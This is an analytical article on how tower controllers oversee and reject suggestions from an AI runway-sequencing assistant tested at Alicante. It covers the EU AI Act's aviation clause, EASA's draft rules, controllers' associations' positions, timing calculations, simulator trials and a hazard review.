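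Article 108 links the Act to aviation by amending the civil aviation regulation, under which the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules. When the Commission writes rules about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account". The original version of Article 108 already covered rules on air traffic management. The stated reason for applying the requirements indirectly is that aviation has its own technical features, and that the Act should not disturb its existing authorities and approval procedures.

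*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan's article from the previous section, describes human monitoring of AI as already enshrined in the EU AI Act. That is true of the Act's general approach but overstates what the Act requires in a control tower. Article 108 binds the Commission but leaves it a good deal of discretion, because taking a requirement into account can mean copying it, adapting it, or explaining why an existing aviation rule is enough.

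The same July amendment is stricter on industrial machinery than on aviation. The Commission must ensure that new machinery rules reflect the Act's high-risk requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission has no deadline, and its duty covers only the requirements for the system itself. It leaves out the obligations of deployers, including the duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

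One can reasonably argue that a second set of duties would only add paperwork, because aviation already has licensing, safety management and incident reporting. Regulation 2017/373, the main European law for air traffic service providers, already requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. Alicante could not have switched on ISA without such an assessment. But the assessment is general, and no article in the regulation specifically requires a check on whether a controller can recognise a bad suggestion from a machine-learning model.

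### What the 2026 amendment changed

Many reports that the EU has delayed the AI Act stem from the July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and they are correct for high-risk systems. The amendment moved the rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

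The high-risk rules slipped to 2028, but the aviation clause moved slightly earlier. *Article 108* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the clause's date as 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date. The Commission must already consider the oversight requirements whenever it writes a relevant aviation rule, but no tower has to do anything until such a rule exists.

The amendment also added the same sentence to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, because Article 108 had missed several of the Commission's powers to make aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a technical correction, which is accurate for most of aviation. It matters somewhat more for towers because one of the seven articles concerns air traffic controllers. The Commission must now consider the oversight requirements when it writes rules on controllers'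 licences as well as on equipment.

All of this depends on whether a sequencing assistant counts as a safety component, a term the amendment also redefined. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would create such a danger.

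A supplier could present ISA as an efficiency tool and argue that its failure would endanger nobody, because a wrong suggestion has no effect until a controller acts on it, and the controller would catch the error.

That argument is circular, however, because it relies on the controller's oversight to show that the software is harmless, then exempts the software from the rules meant to ensure that the oversight works. A wrong landing time can also lead to a go-around, as in the case from Stroeve and colleagues described earlier. A tool that can contribute to two aircraft competing for one runway is better treated as a safety component, and the paragraph on failure supports this reading. No authority has yet had to decide this for a sequencing assistant.

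The Act requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, and this general duty may already apply to the employer of a tower's staff. Since July, organisations have not had to guarantee any particular level of understanding. If tower software falls outside the high-risk category, nothing in Article 2 exempts the employer from this duty.

### Whether the Act bans language models

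The AI Act does not ban large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from safety-critical systems, although some human factors papers state that it does. Article 5 lists the forbidden practices and defines them by what a system does to people. The amendment added two practices, which concern fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

The European Union's amendment provides for generative AI in high-risk systems. It adds an annex of codes for the kinds of AI that independent assessors may be qualified to examine when they check such systems. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers "Agentic AI" among other emerging technologies. The codes do not govern aviation approvals, but there would be little point in qualifying assessors for generative AI in high-risk systems if the Act had banned it from them.

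It would still be hard to bring a language model into a control tower, because its developer would have to show that it performed reliably across all the traffic the tower might face and that its errors did not mislead controllers. The obstacle is a lack of evidence, which better testing methods could overcome. A designer who mistook it for a legal ban might not look for the evidence, or might assume that a different kind of AI had passed a legal test merely because it was not a language model.

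### EASA's draft rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA issued a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The specifications cover data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1 of EASA's scheme) or work with them (Level 2). They would cover ISA's landing-time model. ISA's optimiser does not learn from data, so it would presumably remain under conventional software assurance.

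The specifications are generic and do not yet change the rules for any particular part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to make those changes. EASA's terms of reference for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules to amend. The most relevant to a tower assistant are the rules on controller licensing, air traffic service providers and ground equipment.

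In a September 2026 paper for the heads of civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that a human-centred approach recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not ...". The person needs a clear and workable role, which EASA lists as including "training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery".

An override button would satisfy the wording in Article 14 of the AI Act on disregarding a system's output, but recovery requires more. To recover, a controller who rejects ISA's sequence has to produce another one that works, possibly with an aircraft two miles out.

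In its paper's discussion of human error, EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. The agency's guidance had treated over-reliance partly as a question of ethics, but in slides presented in November 2025, EASA moved it to human factors. This seems the right place, because designers then have to test for over-reliance and reduce it, for example by changing how long a magenta box stays on the screen.

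EASA also expects explanations to suit the situation in which people use them, so ISA's short headlines and its detailed records could both be acceptable. Monitoring continues after the system enters service, and authorities should ask how the operator would detect falling performance or "data drift", a gradual change in the data the system receives. Data drift might occur at Alicante if an airline introduced a new aircraft type that slowed later on the approach than the aircraft in the training data.

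The most useful question EASA suggests to authorities is probably "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A developer would need to answer it by running trials with controllers, including trials in which the assistant is wrong, rather than by pointing to a licence or a procedure.

Under a related principle in the same paper, an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs to be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA does not apply this principle to tower assistants by name, but the same reasoning applies to them. A controller with ten seconds and several aircraft to watch cannot fully and independently verify ISA's sequence by glancing at it, so the developer should not get credit for such a check.

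The legal status of these texts varies a good deal:

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a tower assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applying to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | None directly |
| AI Act, Article 108, and the July 2026 additions | Law since 27 July 2026 | The Commission must consider Article 14 when it writes aviation rules |
| Regulation 2017/373 | Law | The service provider must assess the safety of the change |
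| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | None yet |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026 | None yet |
| EASA guidance of 2024 | Guidance | Developers may follow it voluntarily |
| EASA guidance of June 2026 | Draft guidance | None yet |

The second proposal appears to be running late. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes, and EASA's September paper mentions only the first AI proposal. Under the terms of reference, the milestones are set in the European Plan for Aviation Safety, and EASA expects a fully revised edition of that plan towards the end of 2026. The November slides show the rulemaking phase running from 2024 to 2027, which leaves about a year for a second consultation and for the Commission to adopt the results.

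The finished framework will be only partly binding. EASA plans to support it with "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one way to meet a rule but let an organisation prove that another works equally well. An exact number, such as a minimum time for controllers to respond to a suggestion, would more likely appear there than in the law. The advantage is that EASA can change this material faster than the Commission can change a regulation. However, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems, and such an objection is harder to settle in optional material.

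### What controllers' associations ask for

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) calls for more human control than lawmakers do. Its policies have no legal force, but its member associations can use them in negotiations with employers and regulators. The basis of its current automation policy dates from 1991. According to IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), the controller is to remain "the key element" of the system, and tools must leave them in complete control of the task.

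A separate policy on AI says that such systems should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic control officer). ISA meets this requirement for clearances. Its treatment of unanswered proposals is harder to reconcile with the policy, because the new order stays on the flight strips by default. A design that restored the old order would fit IFATCA's wording better.

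IFATCA wants controllers to have complete control mainly so that they can step in while there is still time when a situation arises that the system's designers did not foresee. Its *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) adds that much of what controllers know, such as how traffic behaves at a particular airport, comes from practice and is difficult to write down. The federation therefore opposes licences that would authorise people to work based solely on the equipment they can operate.

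Another reason concerns attention. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) draws on the psychologist Paul Fitts, who argued in 1951 that people in air traffic control should have active tasks, and on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that more advanced control systems make the human contribution more crucial. The machine takes the easy cases, and the person is left with those it can't handle. IFATCA prefers technology that strengthens what people do over technology that replaces functions one at a time.

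IFATCA also argues that automation can make the job less interesting. It represents the people whose jobs are at stake, and this argument depends more on their interests than its other arguments do. The argument about unforeseen situations is stronger, but it supports keeping controllers able to take over, which is not quite the same as giving them the final say on every routine sequence. An assistant could decide the order of two departures that are still taxiing without making a later emergency harder to handle. IFATCA's case for complete control therefore depends heavily on its argument about attention, that controllers who stop making routine decisions will be less ready for an unusual one.

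The federation's 2024 review keeps a sentence saying that safety tools should not be deactivated, while its 2025 paper says controllers need a way to disable automation when it fails. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if the first refers to working alarms, such as a conflict warning, and the second to faulty equipment. ISA raises a related difficulty, because its off switch needs a stricter procedure if ISA is a safety tool than if it is a convenience.

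### The United States

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, so it writes the rules for its own controllers. The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which mostly covers aircraft, the FAA advises against describing AI in human terms because this can obscure which people are responsible. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming", though both agencies want responsibility to stay with people.

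The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract for SMART in June, describes a planning system that coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. SMART therefore does not raise the question of what a tower controller may reject. It is part of a larger platform for the FAA's national command centre. The FAA complained that it was reacting to bottlenecks it could have predicted, and that staff had to piece together weather, airport capacity and other data from separate screens and spreadsheets. It now hopes to identify some delays days, weeks or months ahead.

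At that distance, software can plan the volume of traffic but not the landing order. Suppose that aircraft land every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour, and that a forecast made before departure is typically wrong by five minutes. A flight could arrive three places earlier or later than predicted, so a landing order based on the forecast would be almost worthless. The forecast of how many flights will arrive in the hour would still be good, because only those due near the start or end of the hour might land outside it. If 50 flights were due in an hour with 40 landing slots, the FAA could hold some at their gates.

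The timing also makes it easier for people to exercise authority, because a traffic manager who doubts a proposed departure time can call the airline. Experience with SMART would therefore provide little evidence about whether an assistant like ISA was safe in an American tower.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has long argued that working controllers should help design and test new equipment. The FAA's June announcement quotes the Transportation Secretary, the FAA administrator, an airline association and the supplier, but nobody from the union. Helping with the design could give controllers a say in when an assistant interrupts them and what happens to a proposal they ignore, but in the United States the right to reject that proposal would have to come from the FAA's own procedures.

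## How a controller rejects a suggestion

Controllers have the right to reject a suggestion, but ISA has no reject button. They reject a change by clearing aircraft in a different order from the one on the screen. This feels natural in a tower, where controllers put every decision into effect through clearances, but when a controller says nothing, the software must infer whether the change has been accepted.

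### One suggestion from start to finish

In the earlier example, KLM321 is due to take off between two landings, but the second arrival, BAW412, is approaching too fast. ISA receives every aircraft's position, track and airspeed each second, so BAW412's predicted landing time gets earlier until the gap for KLM321 is too short. The optimiser then moves BAW412 up to second place and KLM321 back to third.

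ISA reports a change when two successive calculations give different orders for a reason other than a completed landing or take-off or an action by the controller. For example, an arrival may change speed, or a departure may start its engines and enter the calculation for the first time (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*).

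The controller first sees a message that ISA is resequencing, and BAW412's speed turns magenta on the radar display. The two strips then blink and show the new order, along with a reason such as "BAW412 approaching too fast". In the designers' step-by-step analysis of this case, which Stroeve and colleagues reproduce, the message appears ten seconds after the excess speed first shows in the data. That interval comes from a planning diagram, and nobody measured it. When the message appears, ISA is still preparing the explanation, and the controller's task is to wait.

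If the controller thinks there is still time for KLM321 to go first, they click on its strip and give the crew their clearance by radio. ISA registers the click, then returns KLM321 to second place and BAW412 to third. To accept the change, the controller lets BAW412 land first and enters that clearance in the usual way. Stroeve and colleagues call this tacit interaction.

ISA registers the decision from the controller's click, not the radio call. If a busy controller speaks first and clicks five seconds later, the KLM crew are already moving while the strips still show BAW412 ahead of them.

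A rejection may also set off a warning. ISA's designers said that if a controller does something that looks unsafe, the strip blinks and an exclamation mark appears beside it. ISA calculates that the gap is too short for KLM321, so clearing the aircraft into it would count as unsafe. Stroeve and colleagues mention only the restored order in this case, but a warning could plausibly follow while KLM321 is accelerating along the runway. The controller would then have to tell at a glance whether the blinking meant a new suggestion or a danger.

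### Rejecting, reordering and switching off

A controller can overrule ISA in three ways, which differ in how much of its help the controller gives up.

| Action | What the controller does | What ISA does next |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one suggestion | Clears the aircraft that ISA had moved back | Restores the order and keeps making suggestions |
| Change the order by hand | Handles the aircraft in an order of their own | Recalculates around the controller's choice |
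| Switch ISA off | Turns off the sequence recommendations | Stops making suggestions |

Controllers change the order by hand when they have information that ISA lacks. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flying school that starts training flights without notice. The aircraft appear on the radar but have no electronic strips, so ISA leaves them out of the sequence and the controller has no suggestion about them to reject. The controller has to create the strips and find places for the aircraft.

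Switching ISA off makes more sense when the same fault keeps coming back. If an unusual wind makes every predicted landing time too early, a controller might have to reject a suggestion for each departure, and each rejection would take attention away from the runway. But ISA's suggestions also draw attention to possible conflicts, so a controller who turns them off at a busy time may lose those warnings. A designer could avoid this by letting controllers turn off the reordering but keep the warnings.

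### When the controller does nothing

If the controller doesn't react, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the strips, although nobody has cleared either aircraft. The strips then look the same whether the controller agreed with the change, is still thinking about it or didn't see it. Kirwan and colleagues report that some participants in ISA's first simulator trial overlooked the arrows that marked a change. The designers' review team had otherwise judged the alert clear.

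The blinking also stops rather early. ISA's designers allow up to ten seconds for reading the short explanation of a change, so a controller who first looks at the strip after six seconds could still be reading when the blinking ends.

The problem gets worse when one controller takes over from another. The incoming controller has to build a picture of the traffic from the strips and can't tell which parts of the order a colleague chose and which parts ISA set. Kirwan and colleagues recommend adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist. They also describe a failure in which ISA loses its connection to the display and the strips keep showing an old order. A controller could mistake this for a current order that needs no change, so ISA's later design shows the connection status.

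### Whether ISA needs an accept-or-reject button

Between the two simulator trials, a six-person hazard review group that included three tower controllers proposed an "accept or reject function" to guard against false alarms, in which ISA wrongly reports that one aircraft is catching up with another. The group also suggested a short grace period before ISA changes the order. Stroeve and colleagues' 2026 account still describes tacit acceptance, so the project does not seem to have adopted the function.

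A button would help most when the controller disagrees early. If KLM321 is still taxiing when ISA moves it back, the controller may know at once that the change is wrong but can't clear the flight for another two minutes. Until then, the strips show an order the controller has already dismissed, unless the controller rearranges them. A button would restore the old order immediately. With a button, ISA's logs would also show whether the controller accepted a change or never noticed it.

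On the other hand, a button adds work at the busiest times. At 40 movements an hour, an aircraft uses the runway every 90 seconds on average. If half of these movements led to a suggestion, the controller would have to make 20 more clicks an hour, each while looking at the screen instead of the runway. Controllers might start clicking "accept" out of habit, and the log would then record agreement where there was none. A click could also contradict the clearance. For example, a controller might accept the new order and then send KLM321 first because BAW412 has slowed down. The clearance would have to prevail, since crews act on it.

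The controllers who used ISA in the 2025 trial asked for nine improvements, but not for a button. They all agreed that ISA adapted appropriately to their decisions. These results suggest that tacit rejection works well enough in ordinary traffic, but they are weaker evidence about false alarms, the case for which the review group wanted the button.

A single command to keep the current order might be a good compromise. Controllers could use it to reject a change at once, and would have nothing extra to do if they agreed. An unanswered change could stay marked in a steady colour until a clearance settled the order. Moving a departure ahead of an aircraft on final approach would still need the controller's explicit consent, for the safety reasons given earlier.

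### How many seconds a rejection takes

In the earlier case, BAW412 is 4 nautical miles from the runway when its strip starts to blink, which is about 103 seconds away at a steady 140 knots, or 90 seconds at 160 knots. In that time, the controller has to notice the change, judge it and give KLM321 its clearance, and the KLM crew have to respond. The table's times for these steps are assumptions for illustration and do not come from the ISA trials.

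| Time left before BAW412 arrives | At 140 knots | At 160 knots |
|---|---|---|
| When the strip starts to blink | 103 s | 90 s |
| After the controller notices (3 s) | 100 s | 87 s |
| After the controller judges the change (10 s) | 90 s | 77 s |
| After the click and the radio call (5 s) | 85 s | 72 s |
| After the crew reply and start to move (4 s) | 81 s | 68 s |

If KLM321 is waiting beside the runway and again needs 90 seconds to leave the runway clear, the controller is 9 seconds too late at 140 knots and 22 seconds too late at 160. If KLM321 has already lined up and needs only 50 seconds, the controller can reject the suggestion with 31 seconds to spare at 140 knots and 18 at 160. At the same distance, whether the controller can safely reject the suggestion therefore depends on whether KLM321 has already lined up.

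In the harder case, a controller would have a real choice only if ISA made its suggestion at least 112 seconds before BAW412 arrives, when the aircraft is 4.4 miles out at 140 knots or 5 miles out at 160. A controller who wanted a full minute to study the reasons would need the suggestion at 6.3 miles or 7.2 miles, respectively.

The controller can accept the change here by doing nothing, because BAW412 keeps approaching and the KLM crew wait until they hear otherwise. The reverse is true if ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival. The controller then has to act in time to accept the suggestion, and can reject it by leaving the departure where it is. In both cases the deadline is the last moment at which the departure can safely start. A countdown to that moment on the departure's strip would probably help controllers more than blinking, which lasts ten seconds however much time is left.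 The countdown would be only as accurate as the predicted landing time, so it would need a safety margin.

### What the controller needs to judge a suggestion

ISA's designers divided its explanations into layers because a controller with ten seconds can't read much. They used construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. An earlier application to military command systems had six levels, from a ten-second summary to more than an hour's worth of data. Venditti and colleagues describe how the ISA team cut these to four after consulting controllers.

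| Level | What it contains | How the controller opens it | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Click | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for it | Hover over the strip | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Click on the position number | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Click, usually after the session | 1 to 5 minutes |

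By these figures, only the first two levels are useful when deciding about an aircraft 4 miles away. The third suits quieter periods, and the fourth suits debriefings and training.

The wording matters as well as the length. Venditti and colleagues' standard text for level 2 gives the expected time on the runway and the aircraft's new place, for example that BAW412 will land so many seconds before KLM321. Stroeve and colleagues' example instead gives a cause, that BAW412 is approaching too fast. The cause is more useful to a controller who doubts the suggestion, because the controller can compare it with the speed on the radar display. The expected time comes from ISA's own calculation, so the controller can't use it to check the suggestion independently.

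An experiment in another kind of air traffic control supports giving explanations. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, 2025) tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The participants used an AI tool that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, with or without a heat map explaining its proposals. The heat map reduced mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the tool. The task was different from ordering aircraft for a runway, so the result does not carry over directly to a line of text on a flight strip.

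Cartocci and colleagues also discuss earlier research in which explanations were most valuable when controllers disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. When controllers agreed, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload. These findings favour ISA's approach of showing a short reason and letting the controller open the rest. They also suggest making the reason most prominent when a controller starts to clear an aircraft out of ISA's sequence, since that is the clearest sign of disagreement the software gets.

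The prototype lacks uncertainty estimates, which would help with close decisions. Suppose ISA calculates that BAW412 will arrive ten seconds too soon for KLM321 to go first. If its predictions are usually right to within three seconds, the controller has good reason to follow the suggestion. If they are often off by twenty seconds, the controller's own view of the traffic should count for more. ISA's designers said they could add uncertainty estimates to levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is the better place, because level 3 takes a click and up to a minute of reading, so the warning may come too late. A simple mark for "less certain than usual" might be enough.

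An earlier suggestion would give the controller more time, about 26 seconds for each extra mile at 140 knots, but predictions become less reliable with distance. If ISA expects an aircraft to average 140 knots and it averages 145, it arrives about 4 seconds early from 4 miles out and 9 seconds early from 10 miles. Early suggestions will be wrong more often, and ISA may have to reverse some of them. It would make sense to mark an early suggestion as provisional and leave the order on the strips unchanged until the prediction is more reliable.

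### The review against human factors requirements

After the first simulator trial, ISA's designers spent a day with human factors specialists checking the prototype against 95 requirements. These came from HAIQU, the Human-AI Teaming Questionnaire, a web tool that turns standards and research findings into questions for design teams. HAIQU contains 180 requirements in eight areas, but the group left out two areas, training and organisational readiness, because ISA was at too early a stage.

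Stroeve and colleagues describe the results as generally good. Asked about overriding, the designers said that the human always has the final say. A controller who notices that ISA is failing can give the aircraft different instructions or turn ISA off. Their answer does not address how likely a controller is to notice a failure.

ISA did worse on several requirements about the information behind a suggestion. It gave no uncertainty estimates. It also did not show controllers which data it had ignored, because the designers had dropped the two most detailed explanation levels. Controllers could not see the trade-offs in a sequence either, which the designers considered too demanding to follow during live traffic. Their judgment seems right for a controller with ten seconds to decide, though the trade-offs could be useful in a debriefing.

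Stroeve and colleagues write that the unmet requirements did not seem essential for a tool that controllers constantly supervise. This is a weak reason for leaving out uncertainty estimates, because controllers supervising the tool need to know which suggestions deserve a closer look. Stroeve and colleagues do say that developers should review the unmet requirements later to see whether any create risks.

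It is less clear whether controllers can adjust ISA's settings. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states that controllers cannot modify its parameters, but Venditti and colleagues write that the user can change the preset time between consecutive flights. The two accounts may describe different versions of the prototype, or different users. If controllers can change the interval, one who found ISA too cautious could shorten it once instead of rejecting one suggestion after another.

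The people who answered the review's questions had built the system, so the review has the usual weakness of a self-assessment. It was also a discussion of the design, so the team needed a simulator to find out whether controllers could use ISA in heavy traffic.

### The 2025 simulator trial

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers tried the final prototype, one at a time. The five men and three women were aged 23 to 48 and had 3 to 17 years of operational experience, with an average of 8.7. The trial used a full training simulator of the tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. ISA ran on a laptop.

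Each controller learned to use ISA and then worked through a long exercise that included a busy period with 40 arrivals and departures an hour. Using ISA was optional. Afterwards the researchers interviewed the controllers about how useful and accurate ISA was and how well it performed overall. They based the interviews on EASA's guidance for people who work with AI.

The controllers liked the clear explanations and found the display intuitive. They valued ISA most as an additional safety net, because its visual alerts drew attention to possible conflicts. Feedback on whether ISA produced better sequences was more mixed. Some controllers felt ISA adapted well when pilots did not follow instructions, while others gave no specific feedback on this. Controllers also described occasions when ISA could have been more efficient.

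Their requests for improvement fall into a few groups:

- They wanted more visible sequence changes, sounds for critical warnings and a clearer meaning for the blinking and the exclamation mark.
- They wanted shorter explanations, especially in heavy traffic, with symbols in place of some of the text and less detail by default at the higher levels.
- They wanted faster updates and recalculations, and earlier explanations to give them more time to react.
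- They wanted ISA to be less conservative, with a better balance between safety and efficiency.

The complaint about lag is probably the most serious for a controller's ability to reject a suggestion. At 160 knots, an aircraft covers about 400 metres in five seconds. If ISA takes five seconds longer to update, the controller has five seconds less to decide, and the time available may already be too short. Lag after a rejection is also a problem, because the strips keep showing the order the controller has just overruled.

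The complaint about conservatism is harder to fix. A cautious assistant causes more rejections because it moves KLM321 back even when an experienced controller could safely send it first. With smaller margins, ISA would make fewer needless suggestions, but those it did make would leave the controller less time. The right margin also varies, since some controllers work with tighter gaps than others. Stroeve and colleagues rate ISA's present effect on efficiency as neutral, and conclude that ISA would have to learn each controller's way of working to improve efficiency. They warn that personal settings could affect teamwork and training, because different controllers' versions of ISA would judge risk differently. For example, a controller taking over a position might inherit a sequence with tighter gaps than they would have chosen.

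This result is disappointing for a tool meant to help a tower handle more traffic, though it is better for a warning system. The developers could reasonably make warnings ISA's main purpose. ISA would then alert the controller, who would find the new order, when a gap looked too short.

The trial had only eight controllers, and the published findings are mostly opinions. Even if all eight agree on something, the share of all controllers who would agree could be as low as about 69%, using a 95% confidence limit and treating the eight as a random sample. Stroeve and colleagues do not say how many suggestions the controllers accepted, rejected or missed, or how long they took to respond. They also report no comparison with the same traffic without ISA. HAIKU's second validation report covers the project's trials separately and is listed among the public results in CORDIS's *Human AI teaming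 Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*.

ISA's predictions were probably more accurate in the simulator than they would be at the real airport, because the landing-time model was trained on simulated flights. The researchers also did not deliberately insert wrong suggestions, so the trial could not measure how often controllers would have caught them.

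## Whether controllers notice wrong suggestions

A controller can correct a wrong order from ISA by clearing the aircraft in a different one, but only after noticing the mistake. Otherwise, the aircraft use the runway in the wrong order. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they can both recognise the need to act and carry out the action. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

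### How ISA and the controller can each be wrong

ISA can miss a problem, report one that doesn't exist, or propose an order that looks reasonable but is wrong. If BAW412 is catching up with the aircraft ahead and ISA gives no warning, the controller has to spot the problem in the traffic. If ISA reports that BAW412 is too fast when its speed is normal, the controller can check the radar display. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) makes the same distinction between missed and false alarms for alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft are getting too close.

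A plausible but wrong order is harder to catch. Suppose BAW412 really is fast, but KLM321 could still take off with ten seconds to spare. ISA predicts that BAW412 will land earlier than it actually would, and moves it ahead. The reason on the strip is true and the new order breaks no rule, so a controller who checks the speed will think ISA is right. Only a separate estimate of the landing time would reveal the mistake. This error delays KLM321. It is more dangerous if ISA predicts too late a landing and moves a departure into a gap that is too short.

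The controller can also make two kinds of mistake:

| | ISA's suggestion is right | ISA's suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows it | The traffic benefits | Possible over-reliance |
| Controller rejects it | Possible unjustified rejection | The controller prevents an error |

The table uses the word "possible" because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a controller over-relied on ISA. Over-reliance means trusting ISA more than its accuracy in the situation justifies. A controller who follows a wrong suggestion that nobody could have recognised as wrong has not over-relied on it, but one who stops checking has, even if every suggestion that day is right. A trial also has to count both how often controllers accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones, because a controller who rejected everything would catch every error.

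Controllers already work with tools that are sometimes wrong. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic control in the UK, found that the work is still safe because controllers know when a tool is likely to fail and how to work around it. They learn this from daily use and colleagues. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) adds that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt, and are trained never to rely solely on tools for a decision.

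This is good evidence that an assistant need not be perfect, but controllers know the tools in these studies well. At first, nobody in a tower would know in which winds ISA's landing times are wrong, and retraining the model could change which winds those are. Comparing tools also helps only if they can fail separately. If ISA and the radar display receive the same faulty position, comparing them will not reveal the error.

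### What the hazard review found

Between ISA's two simulator trials, six people spent a day in Madrid working out what could go wrong. They were a chairman and a secretary with human factors experience, three tower controllers who had used ISA in the first trial, and ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor. (A summary table in Stroeve and colleagues gives the number as seven.) The group used a method called HAZOP, applying guide words such as "not done", "other than" and "too late" to each step of a task.

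The review covered three scenarios: a normal change of sequence, a handover between controllers and a go-around. The group spent most of its time on the normal change because it would happen most often.

"Not done" meant that ISA failed to detect that BAW412 was starting to catch up, for example because of a software fault or lost radar data. The group did not regard this as a safety problem, because they expected the controller to change the order anyway, perhaps a little late after coming to rely on ISA. "Other than" meant a false alarm, in which ISA reported a catch-up that wasn't happening. The group considered this more serious because it would damage controllers' and pilots' trust more and could lead to a more dangerous order, perhaps ending in a go-around.

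The safeguards the group listed support this ranking. If ISA misses a catch-up, the controller may notice it, and so may the flight crew during their landing checks. The only existing safeguard listed for a false alarm is that the controller can take control of the sequence, which the controller will do only after recognising that the alarm is false.

The ranking is less certain than it appears, however. The group's own table lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible result of a missed catch-up. Also, the controller can be expected to spot the aircraft only if they are still looking for it. That is reasonable to assume when ISA is new, but less so after several years in which ISA has nearly always given the warning first.

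Besides the grace period and the accept-or-reject function described earlier, the group proposed:

- a safety analysis of how ISA can fail and when it gives false alarms
- training to recognise false alarms and recover from them
- a limit of three strips per change, so that one change does not set off a cascade of others
- test scenarios in which ISA fails, to see whether controllers notice

The group also considered a crew declaring a medical emergency or a fuel shortage. A separate safety check found that ISA's designers had not yet dealt with fuel emergencies, hijackings or military activity. In such cases, ISA's sequence could fit the data it has but be wrong for the actual situation. The controller is fairly likely to catch this kind of error after hearing the emergency call on the radio, but has no such signal when a landing time is wrong by fifteen seconds.

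No data scientists took part, so the review covered what ISA shows and how the controller reacts, but not how errors arise inside the landing-time model. By the end of the day, the controllers and the product owner felt they could compensate for the failures they had identified. Their confidence is weak evidence about normal work, because they had just spent a day thinking about how ISA fails, whereas a controller on an ordinary shift would have no particular reason to expect an error.

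### The distracted controller and the mistaken controller

Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the risks with the two scenarios mentioned earlier. In one, ISA moves a waiting departure ahead of an arrival, and a distracted controller misses the change. When the controller looks back at the strips, they follow the new order but clear the departure too late, and the arriving crew has to go around.

This can happen even when ISA has predicted the landing time correctly. Suppose the arrival is 130 seconds away and the departure needs 90 seconds, which leaves 40 to spare. If the distraction takes 25 seconds and the controller needs another 20 to understand the new order and give the clearance, the departure starts 5 seconds too late. If the arrival is actually 115 seconds away, the departure starts 20 seconds too late.

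A good suggestion can become a bad one while the controller is looking elsewhere. ISA keeps recalculating and might put the arrival back in first place, but the controllers in the 2025 trial complained about slow updates. The controller needs to know whether the order is still safe, but the strips don't show this.

In the other scenario, the controller disagrees with ISA's suggestion and clears a departure that ISA had moved back. If ISA's landing time for the arrival is wrong, the override prevents a needless delay. If the arrival has taken a shorter route, the suggestion was correct, and the override may force the arriving crew to go around.

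Telling controllers to be more sceptical therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because they would catch more wrong suggestions but also reject more right ones. It would help more to ask whether ISA or the controller has better information. ISA can detect excess speed farther out than a controller normally would, so its suggestions about distant arrivals deserve some weight. But the controller may know that the KLM crew are slow to respond, or that a vehicle is about to cross the runway.

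Either scenario could end in a collision if nobody recognises the danger in time, but nobody knows how likely that is. Researchers have not yet tested how often controllers detect deliberately wrong suggestions from ISA. The hazard review recommended such a test in a further trial or later training, but the 2025 trial did not include one.

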